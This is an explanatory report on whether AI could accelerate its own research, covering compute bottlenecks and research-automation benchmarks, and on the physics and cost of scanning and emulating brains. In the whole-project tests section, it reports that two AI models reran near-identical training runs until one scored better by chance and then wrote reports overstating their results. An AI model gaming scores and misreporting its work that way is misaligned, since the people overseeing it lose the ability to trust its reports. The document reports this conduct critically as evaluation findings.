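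Past growth cannot show whether AI makes research speed itself up, because staff and chips have also been increasing. Anthropic reported that the code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This shows AI taking a larger part in the work, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that greater participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. To test for one, a company would have to hold its other inputs constant and see whether progress still sped up, which no company is likely to do.

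### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and other preparatory work, and 10 per cent for the final training runs. If AI supplied a million researchers and the number of chips stayed the same, most of those researchers might have no chips to run experiments on.

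How bad this would be depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose that share also measures how much labour contributes, as in a common economic model where each input can partly replace the others. Ten times as much labour with the same chips then gives only 2.2 times as much research effort, and the return to research would have to exceed 3 for growth to speed up. If labour and chips cannot replace each other at all, extra researchers add nothing without more chips.

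In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to estimate how well labour and computing can substitute for each other. They were good substitutes in one version of the analysis, but almost impossible to substitute in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

The gains from better algorithms may also depend on bigger machines. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest training runs and 1.5 for small ones. If the gains do depend on scale, better algorithms would be much less useful without new chips to run them on. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large machines, because they have been expanding theirs every year, and might have found others if chips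 had been scarce.

Those who expect an intelligence explosion also reply that a better researcher gets more out of each experiment, so improving the researchers has the same effect as adding chips.

### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this directly. It gave AI models eight problems from AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept the details secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and had to finish within 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules with the same AI programmer, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

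The score, or multiplier, is a ratio of computing time. A model that needs 10 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 20 has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then.

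The quality of the final results has grown much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because many hours of computing towards the end of a run may produce only a small improvement, so a slightly better model can save a great deal of time. The time saved is the relevant measure for the feedback loop as long as computing is the scarce resource, but it is a weaker guide to how good the research can get.

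When Jaffe and Sherburn added these results to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out skill at choosing experiments, the loop passed the threshold for most plausible values. But this assumes that AI directs all the experiments and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the budget still pays for human researchers, the loop can sustain itself only under favourable assumptions, and it cannot do so at all if experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending, as they probably do today. So the threshold may lie close to full automation, and a laboratory does not pass it just by having AI that is better than experts at one part of the job.

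The eight problems also suited the models unusually well, because they fitted on one chip and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in a variant of four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also sorted 540 of the models' entries by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. The human entries had none either, so the test did not reward invention enough to distinguish models from people on originality.

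AI looks weaker at choosing which problem to work on. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models read seven recent papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of them, nearly half, as sound, valuable and new. But the evidence did not show that the experiments the models ranked highest were better than the ones they had written down first.

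*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The proposals agreed with human choices of earlier work to build on at 26 per cent of the level of agreement among people, and with human choices of ideas at only 18 per cent. Using up to 17 times as many AI agents did not close the gap. The test's obvious weakness is that an AI with better ideas than the human community would also score badly. Still, the levelling off matters for the growth model, where R is supposed to rise as copies of the AI multiply, because λ is small if a thousand copies propose much the same things as a hundred.

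### How well AI carries out whole projects

Two other tests gave AI a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one of them. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

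GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for its technique being slower, and it apparently did so by adapting known methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that overstated the results. Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but still didn't match it.

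The comparison is harsher than it looks, because Epoch AI picked a human technique that had worked. Most human teams given the same chips and the same week would probably not have matched it either. The inflated reports weaken the case for feedback more, because if people have to check every result, the speed of the whole loop depends on how fast they can do it.

In the other test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data has drifted from what a model was trained on. The AI had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

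Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and began with hypotheses much like the authors' own. Its two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. In one project it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In both it dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and used less than half of its model-use budget. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again, as they needed to. GPT-5.6 Sol, tried on one of the papers with different software, failed in much the same ways.

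Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. But an outdated model alone cannot explain the result. The same model, Opus 4.8, had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, nearly matching the best experts. It could choose experiments well when a score measured its progress, but it could not judge when an open question had been answered well enough or when to give up an approach.

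This unevenness affects the growth model. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing to zero, training still needs half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for a period in which progress accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at, then slows to the pace of the rest. During the acceleration, the data would look just like the start of an explosion.

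AI companies have already let models help make other models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the final stages of training for Luna, a smaller model, from rather loose instructions. But Luna was weaker than Sol, and Good's argument requires each machine to make one better than itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in that family reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

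### Mathematics

AI has not yet produced results in AI research comparable to those in mathematics. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, released solutions to 372 of them. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), each solution took on average only as much computing as three hours of reasoning by one of the company's public models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, and that 90 of the problems came from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

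OpenAI did not release data on the problems that the model failed to solve, so its limits are hard to judge. The problems it solved came from across mathematics, including algebra, geometry, probability and logic, and experts had failed to solve some of them for decades. The Hindustan Times also reports that, a month earlier, the same model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

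This is a very large gain in ability. As the research tests showed, mathematics suits AI because the problems are already defined, a computer can check a proof, and nobody has to wait for an experiment. The count does not show that solving problems made the AI better at solving more of them. A more capable new model will solve the existing problems that it can, and the number solved per month can then fall until a stronger model is released.

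In mathematics, AI results do feed further research. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometric conjecture from 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human mathematicians adapted the counterexample's central technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture. This is an example of the second premise, that the product of one stage serves as a tool for the next.

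An intelligence explosion would also require the results to improve AI. The result in the October release most likely to do so is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Multiplying them takes up most of the computing in training and running AI models. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices now grows as n^2.25, down from about n^2.37 with the best earlier methods. But the new method saves steps only on enormous matrices, and it has not yet made any model cheaper to train. According to a comment quoted by thezvi, nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

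## Scanning a human brain: what it takes and what it costs

Uploading starts with a physical measurement, unlike proving theorems, which AI can do by computation alone. Somebody has to record how the neurons in one particular brain connect, because nobody can work that out from general knowledge of brains. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the human genome holds about a hundred million bytes of useful information and a scanned brain holds thousands of trillions. Most of the difference comes from growth and experience and exists only in the individual brain.

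### What Kurzweil expected

Kurzweil expected scanners to improve as computers had. In a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, he claimed that the resolution of non-invasive brain scanning was doubling every year. A magazine passage quoted in a mailing-list post, *RE: trends in brain imaging* (mez, 2001), specifies resolution per unit of volume. At that rate, the width of the smallest visible detail would halve every three years, because volume has three dimensions.

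Hospital scanners that record brain activity show details 2 or 3 millimetres across. Twenty-six doublings between 2000 and 2026 would have reduced that to 5 to 7 micrometres, about the size of a red blood cell. Robert Sanders of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a research scanner that shows details 0.4 millimetres across, still 50 to 80 times coarser than the forecast.

Pictures of the brain's anatomy have improved even less. Kurzweil's 2005 chart of the trend, *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*, cites a paper from 2000 on images 2,000 points across. On a head 20 centimetres wide, each point covers 0.1 millimetres, though the slices were much thicker. In 2024 a French team with an 11.7-tesla magnet, the strongest ever used on people's heads, published images with points 0.2 millimetres wide. Their scans were faster, taking only a few minutes, but no sharper.

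Kurzweil also forecast scanning from inside the brain. In 2001 he expected "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells, to be doing this by around 2030, and he expected complete maps of every relevant feature of the human brain by the third decade of the century. According to Boing Boing (2011), he later predicted routine scanning and uploading by the late 2030s. In his 2024 book, he expects nanobots to copy the data in a living brain in the early 2040s. Nanobot scanning was therefore about 29 years away in his 2001 forecast and about 18 years away in his 2024 forecast, a reduction of about 11 years over a period of 23 years.

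The third decade ends in 2030, and the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely belongs to a fruit fly.

### The size of the job

The brain's 86 billion neurons connect at more than 100 trillion junctions, called synapses, within roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. Tracing the thinnest fibres requires distinguishing features about 15 nanometres across. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) estimates that the scan needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a few tens of nanometres in size.

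In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain would take up about 1.7 million petabytes.

### Why scanners cannot see through the skull

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) picks up faint radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Halving the width of a voxel leaves an eighth as much water in it, and so an eighth of the signal. Averaging repeated measurements improves the signal-to-noise ratio only with the square root of the scanning time, so an equally clear picture at twice the resolution takes 64 times as long, and scanning time in general rises with the sixth power of the resolution.

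Going from 0.4 millimetres to 15 nanometres makes the resolution about 27,000 times finer. By this rule, a scan that now takes ten minutes would take hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. Stronger magnets and better detectors help, but they cannot make up a difference that large.

Water molecules also drift several micrometres in a hundredth of a second, which blurs the image. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues calculated in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) that this limits MRI of a working mouse brain to details of about 40 micrometres. Preserved tissue allows much longer scans. According to bb.lv's *Биологи США установили, что мозг мыши практически неисчерпаем* (2025), researchers at Duke University imaged mouse brains inside their skulls at 15 micrometres. By volume, that is 2.4 million times the resolution of a hospital scanner, but it is still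 a thousand times too coarse in each direction to show the finest wiring.

Light scatters in brain tissue after travelling 25 to 200 micrometres. Even if that distance is 200 micrometres, light must travel 250 times as far to reach a point five centimetres deep, and the fraction that arrives unscattered is e^(−250), or about 10^(−109). Infrared light lets a microscope see one or two millimetres deep. Ultrasound would need a frequency of about 100 megahertz to pick out single cells, and bone and brain absorb most of it at that frequency. X-rays pass through bone, but resolving 15-nanometre details requires a dose far above the lethal level for a person.

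Neuroscientists who want to watch a whole brain have looked for an animal whose brain light can reach. In June 2026, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia announced that it would build a large programme around *Danionella*, a tiny fish. The fish has see-through skin and no top to its skull, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026).

### Whether nanobots could do it

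To avoid scanning through the skull, Kurzweil proposed sending billions of nanobots through the capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, to examine every connection at close range and transmit the results by radio. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, he said the only obstacle was size: "We just can't make the nanobots small enough, not yet anyway."

Electronics have shrunk nearly enough to pass through capillaries. Marblestone and colleagues expected that by about 2016 the equivalent of Intel's first microprocessor would fit on a chip 10 micrometres square. The average capillary is 8 micrometres wide, and the narrowest are 3 or 4. Red blood cells fold to get through, but a chip cannot, and blocking many capillaries causes a stroke.

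A nanobot in a capillary is also further from the wiring than Kurzweil's description suggests. Capillaries lie about 73 micrometres apart, so a synapse midway between two of them is about 36 micrometres from either. That is more than 2,000 times the width of the 15-nanometre details the nanobot has to resolve. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve details that small at any distance, and electron beams need a vacuum. To get closer, the nanobots would have to leave the bloodstream and push through the tissue, which has very little free space.

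Power is a bigger obstacle. A commercial radio tag, one of the simplest wireless chips, uses about 10 microwatts. A billion of them would use 10 kilowatts, while the brain itself runs on about 15 watts. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a half-gram mouse brain can get rid of about 40 milliwatts of extra heat before it warms by 2 °C. At the same rate per gram, a human brain could get rid of roughly 100 watts, or a tenth of a microwatt for each of a billion nanobots. Each nanobot would have to do far more than a radio tag with a hundredth of the power.

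Getting even the tag's 10 microwatts to something the size of a cell is hard.

- A copper loop 10 micrometres wide, in a one-tesla magnetic field that switches a thousand times a second, collects 15 femtowatts, roughly a billionth of what the tag needs.
- A solar cell 10 micrometres square would need light about 300 times as intense as full sunlight.
- A fuel cell running on blood sugar could in theory supply 11 microwatts, but it would be 25 micrometres wide and would not fit in a capillary. Existing fuel cells of this kind would also have to improve at least ten-thousandfold.

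The nanobots must then transmit their data. A radio tag uses about 8 × 10^(−11) joules per bit. At that rate, sending 1.7 × 10^21 bytes within the 100-watt heat limit would take more than 300 years. Transmission would be much easier if, as Kurzweil expected, a finished scan held only thousands of trillions of bytes, since the nanobots could send 10^16 bytes in less than a day. But they would first have to turn raw images into a wiring diagram inside the brain, a job that now requires data centres.

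None of this makes nanobots impossible. Marblestone and colleagues quote the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that no law of physics rules out tools that observe a brain from within. But they estimated that electronics had to become at least a hundred to a thousand times more efficient just to record the activity of every neuron in a mouse. Kurzweil was relying on the shrinking of electronics to deliver the gains nanobots need. Those gains have slowed since about 2005, because chips have stayed at a supply voltage of around one volt and shrinking the transistors saves less energy than it used to.

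### Cutting a brain up

Every complete map so far comes from a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that lock its molecules in place. For an electron microscope, they then soak it in a heavy metal such as osmium, because unstained tissue gives almost no contrast. The metal has to spread evenly, which is harder in a bigger block. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 proposal to map a mouse brain, lists uniform staining of nearly a cubic centimetre among the problems still to be solved, and a human brain is over a thousand times that size.

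The next step is to slice the brain. One cubic millimetre of mouse brain made about 25,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long and would make nearly four million, each far too wide for any existing machine to cut in one piece. Technicians would first have to divide the brain into small blocks without losing material at the cuts. If a slice is lost, each fibre that ran through it is left with a gap, and somebody has to guess which ends belong together.

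The electron microscope then photographs every slice. For the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

Expansion microscopy uses light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly. If the tissue becomes 20 times as wide, a 15-nanometre feature grows to 300 nanometres, which an ordinary light microscope can see. Light microscopes are cheaper, and coloured labels can mark the molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss. But swelling by 20 in each direction multiplies volume by 8,000, so a human brain would become nearly ten cubic metres of gel.

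Software then traces each neuron from image to image. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that, for the latest fly map, a generative AI model filled the small gaps where blocks of tissue had come apart, and a second model followed each neuron through the volume by filling the space inside its membrane.

Finally, people correct the mistakes, a step called proofreading. One wrong join can merge two neurons and give each the other's connections. According to Sven Truckenbrodt, mapping one neuron takes 30 hours of manual work and costs £1,000. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 1.3 billion working years.

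### From the worm to a grain of mouse brain

| Sample | Published | Contents | Whole brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 neurons | Yes |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | about 140,000 neurons | Yes |
| Human cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | about 57,000 cells | About a millionth |
| Mouse cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | about 200,000 cells | About a 400th |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | over 166,000 neurons | Yes |

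The mouse sample took the most work. Carl Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that the American government began the $100 million project in 2016. It took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The scientists recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the same tissue and found 523 million synapses, a figure from Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. Proofreaders had fully checked only a small share of the cells by publication.

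In September 2026 Google and Janelia published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* puts the count at over 166,000 neurons. Fish are next. By September 2025 researchers had imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish and traced them by computer, and Zanichelli and colleagues reported that proofreading was under way. Janelia also plans a complete map of *Danionella*, a fish with about three times as many neurons as the fly.

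Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and the money spent so far is small compared with the task. The first round of an American programme to develop the methods came to $150 million over five years, according to NINDS, the US neurology institute. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave $19 million for an electron microscopy centre that Bock will lead. WAMC's *University of Vermont receives federal grant for advanced brain imaging research* (2026) quotes him as saying that imaging and AI have matured enough in the last five years for wider use. According to The Transmitter, he wants to use them to map many small samples for other researchers, including tissues outside the brain, rather than a bigger brain.

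### The price of a mouse and of a person

The best-known estimate for a mammal is the 2023 mouse estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives its main figures. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading, which Wellcome puts at about 100,000 person-years, would cost another $7–21 billion, and the work could take 17 years in all.

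Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer, bringing the total to between $8 billion and $22 billion. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a non-profit trying to get rid of proofreading, says that proofreading makes up more than 95 per cent of the cost. That fits the top of Wellcome's range, but at the bottom the share is about 86 per cent.

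The Asimov Press essay argues that mapping a mouse brain now takes only about $100 million and five years. Its estimate relies on three advances, including twentyfold expansion of the tissue, which lets light microscopes do the imaging, and PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google. PATHFINDER processes about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, so a mouse brain would take it about six million hours. If a person had to attend throughout, that would be about 3,000 working years, compared with Wellcome's 100,000.

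The third advance is E11 Bio's protein barcodes. Researchers give neurons genes for random subsets of 18 marker proteins, which allows 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. When a fibre disappears in one place and another appears nearby, software can check whether their barcodes match. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so about 270 would share each barcode, which matters little if those neurons are far apart.

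The $100 million is a projection. E11 Bio's pilot covered part of one region of a mouse brain, and Payne's plan requires the imaged volume to grow about tenfold every year. The estimate may still be roughly right, because each part of the method works on small samples, but staining and slicing have caused trouble before when scaled up.

Barcodes also suit mice better than people, because a neuron has to be alive to make the proteins. Uploading someone this way would require doctors to put new genes into nearly every neuron in the brain while the person was still alive.

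Few people have estimated the cost of a human scan, but scaling up the mouse figures gives a rough estimate. A human brain has about 2,900 times the volume of a mouse brain and 1,200 times as many neurons. The table scales the zebrafish figures by number of neurons and the others by volume.

| Basis of the estimate | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| The cubic-millimetre project, at $100 million per cubic millimetre | $42 billion | $120 trillion |
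| Electron microscopy, from Wellcome's figures | $8–22 billion | $23–63 trillion |
| Recent zebrafish work, at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Expansion, barcodes and AI tracing, as projected | $100 million | $290 billion |
| Payne's lowest figure for repeat scans | $10 million | $29 billion |

The estimate in the top row is about one year of world output. It is too high, because the mouse project's budget also covered activity recordings and method development. The estimate in the bottom row assumes that every part of the new method works and that someone else has paid to develop it. Even then, scanning one person would cost $29 billion. Neuroscientists can learn a great deal from one reference mouse, but each upload needs its own scan.

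Storage adds to the cost. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, which scales to about $3 trillion for a human brain. Software would instead have to extract the wiring as the images arrived and then delete them, so the images couldn't be rechecked if a mistake was found later.

### Whether this is accelerating returns

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. This 165-fold drop took nearly forty years, so the cost halved about every 5.3 years, while the price of computing now halves every 1.7 years. If the mapping cost continued to halve every 5.3 years from $100 per neuron, a human brain scan would cost $1 million in the late 2140s.

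Two data points cannot show whether the fall in cost per neuron is speeding up, and these two come from very different animals. Much of the fall probably came late, because nobody mapped another whole brain in comparable detail for decades after the worm. Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million would cost $1.43 per neuron. If someone does this by about 2031, the cost per neuron will have halved roughly once a year since the zebrafish work. That would give Kurzweil a real case of acceleration, which so far has only been forecast.

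Tracing has improved most, and Kurzweil's mechanism did operate there. Gerry Rubin, a senior scientist on the male fly project, recalled in the International Business Times report that the laboratory mapping the worm had bought a giant computer for the job by 1971. After about two years its scientists realised the machine was nowhere near powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers. Fifty years of progress in computing made automatic tracing possible, and AI made it accurate enough to use on a fly.

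Even if aligning, tracing and proofreading were free, imaging would still cost $200–300 million for Wellcome's mouse and $570–860 billion for a human brain. Payne's projected hundredfold saving therefore depends on cheaper microscopes as well as AI. Imaging a human brain in five years at the speed Wellcome assumed would take about 57,000 electron microscopes. AI might help engineers design faster ones, but someone would still have to build them, and the staining and cutting would still have to work on every block.

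Kurzweil's best precedent is the human genome, which he mentioned in 2001 as another scan that had once seemed daunting. Reading one genome cost about $95 million that year and about $500 in 2022, a fall of nearly 200,000 times. Sequencing is a physical measurement, and for several years it got cheaper much faster than computing did. A fall of the same size would bring the $290 billion human scan down to about $1.5 million. Sequencing became this cheap because chemists could make as many copies of a tiny DNA sample as they needed, and machines could then read millions of fragments at once. But nobody can copy a brain before reading it, and every cubic millimetre has to go under a microscope.

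## Turning a brain scan into a working emulation

Even a perfect connectome would be like a circuit diagram that shows every wire but no component values. To emulate the brain, engineers would also need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strongly each synapse excites or inhibits its target, which chemicals are altering the circuit, and how the connections change with use.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

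Most neurons communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses sent when their voltage crosses a threshold. The simplest useful model of this is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming signals raise its voltage, the voltage drains away between signals, and the neuron fires and resets when it reaches the threshold. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating one can take as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952 tracks the ions that flow through the cell membrane. It reproduces the shape of real spikes but takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, because its branches process signals before they reach the cell body. Each added level of detail brings more parameters that modellers have to measure or guess.

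A synapse can excite the receiving neuron or inhibit it. Researchers infer which from the neurotransmitter, the chemical the synapse releases, and software can now predict the neurotransmitter from electron microscope images. To study synaptic strength, Holler and colleagues recorded signals between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the tissue under an electron microscope. They found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. This is encouraging for uploading because it means a dead brain keeps at least some of the missing values.

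Other chemicals act outside the synapses. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, but its genome codes for more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can alter a circuit for seconds or hours. Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because chemicals carried them outside the synapses.

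An emulated brain would also need a body, real or simulated, to send it sensations and carry out its commands. Neuroscientists disagree about how closely that body must resemble the original. Physical skills depend on the length and weight of a person's limbs, and hormones affect mood. But people lose limbs or receive cochlear implants without losing their memories, so a simpler body might be enough if the emulation could adapt to it.

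### From milliseconds to weeks

The processes that an emulation must reproduce run at very different speeds, and neuroscientists understand the slow ones least.

| Timescale | What happens | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Neurons fire and signals cross synapses | Well-tested equations |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Busy synapses briefly weaken or strengthen | Simple models fit experiments well |
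| Seconds to hours | Neuropeptides and hormones alter circuits | Sensors exist for only a few of the chemicals |
| Minutes to days | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Several rules, based mostly on laboratory experiments |
| Days to weeks | Neurons form new connections and lose old ones | Few measurements and no general rule |

The best-known rule for lasting changes in synapses depends on the timing of spikes. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Simple versions of this rule fail when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Better versions either consider several spikes together or track the calcium that flows into the cell.

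Lasting changes are hard to study because they unfold over hours or days in living tissue, through long chains of molecular reactions. Electron microscopes need dead tissue, so nobody can use one to image the same circuit before and after learning.

Most large brain models avoid the problem by leaving out long-term change. Activity can circulate in such a model for a while after it responds to a signal, but once the activity dies away, the model returns to its earlier state and has learned and remembered nothing. The closest human case is Henry Molaison. In 1953, an operation removed most of his hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. Afterwards he could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. He could still learn new physical skills, though, which an upload with fixed connections could not.

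An upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might seem fine at first. But if an error strengthened its synapses by an extra 0.1 per cent each day, and nothing corrected it, they would be 44 per cent too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that keep their activity within bounds, and an emulation would have to reproduce these mechanisms too.

### Forty years with a map of the worm

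Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, and nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of it.

OpenWorm, an open-source project launched in 2011, combined the worm's wiring diagram with models of its cells and muscles. Researchers had measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane, so the modellers estimated the rest from similar channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the body without receiving sensory signals from it.

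BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds that feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The team checked its neuron models against electrical recordings for five neurons and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from real worms. The virtual worm follows a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag, and it moves forward poorly if the modellers remove its synapses.

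This is the best worm model so far, but its success is little evidence of what any real worm's synapses are like. The program selected synapses that would reproduce the recordings, and many different combinations could have done so. The model also has fewer than half the worm's neurons and only one behaviour, whereas real worms sleep, search for mates and learn which smells lead to food.

Simeon and colleagues left out biological detail and trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' next activity. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Judging by how quickly the errors shrank as the training data grew, predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

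In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on digital brains, concludes from the worm's history that a wiring diagram alone has too little information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. The experiments on chemical signals support him, but the worm may be an unusually bad test. Many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on chemicals outside the synapses. It is also hard to record. Asimov Press reports that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and that nobody has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once.

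The original map also combined parts of several worms. Later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Emulating a particular worm would therefore require a map and recordings from that worm, and emulating a particular person would presumably be no easier.

### The fly that somebody said they had uploaded

Wiring alone has worked better for the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Philip Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that represents each of more than 125,000 neurons as a simple integrate-and-fire unit and takes the strengths of 50 million connections from the connectome. Software predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter, which determined whether the neuron excited or inhibited others. When the researchers activated the sugar-tasting neurons in the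 model, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. The model also correctly predicted which neurons a real fly needs for this response.

That is a striking result for a model that contains little besides wiring. But feeding is an innate response that all healthy flies share, so the result doesn't show that a model can capture what one individual has learned, as an upload must. According to Asimov Press, the team also silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

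In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and eating, with its neurons shown flickering alongside. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team, which includes Shiu, connected the Berkeley model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. When the body touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Some of these steer, one type sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. The team set by hand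 how strongly each one affects the body. The model also includes the fly's visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects the fly's behavior. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

The most detailed criticism came from *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on the blog of the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston. It explains that the virtual body came with controllers trained to walk and groom, so the brain model only had to select one. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it reached sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. A better demonstration would have included a control, such as the same fly with its connections shuffled, to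 test whether the connectome made any difference.

Andregg told *The Verge* that uploading comes in levels. According to the post, that standard would make any brain model built on anatomical wiring a partial upload, including the Berkeley model before Eon gave it a body.

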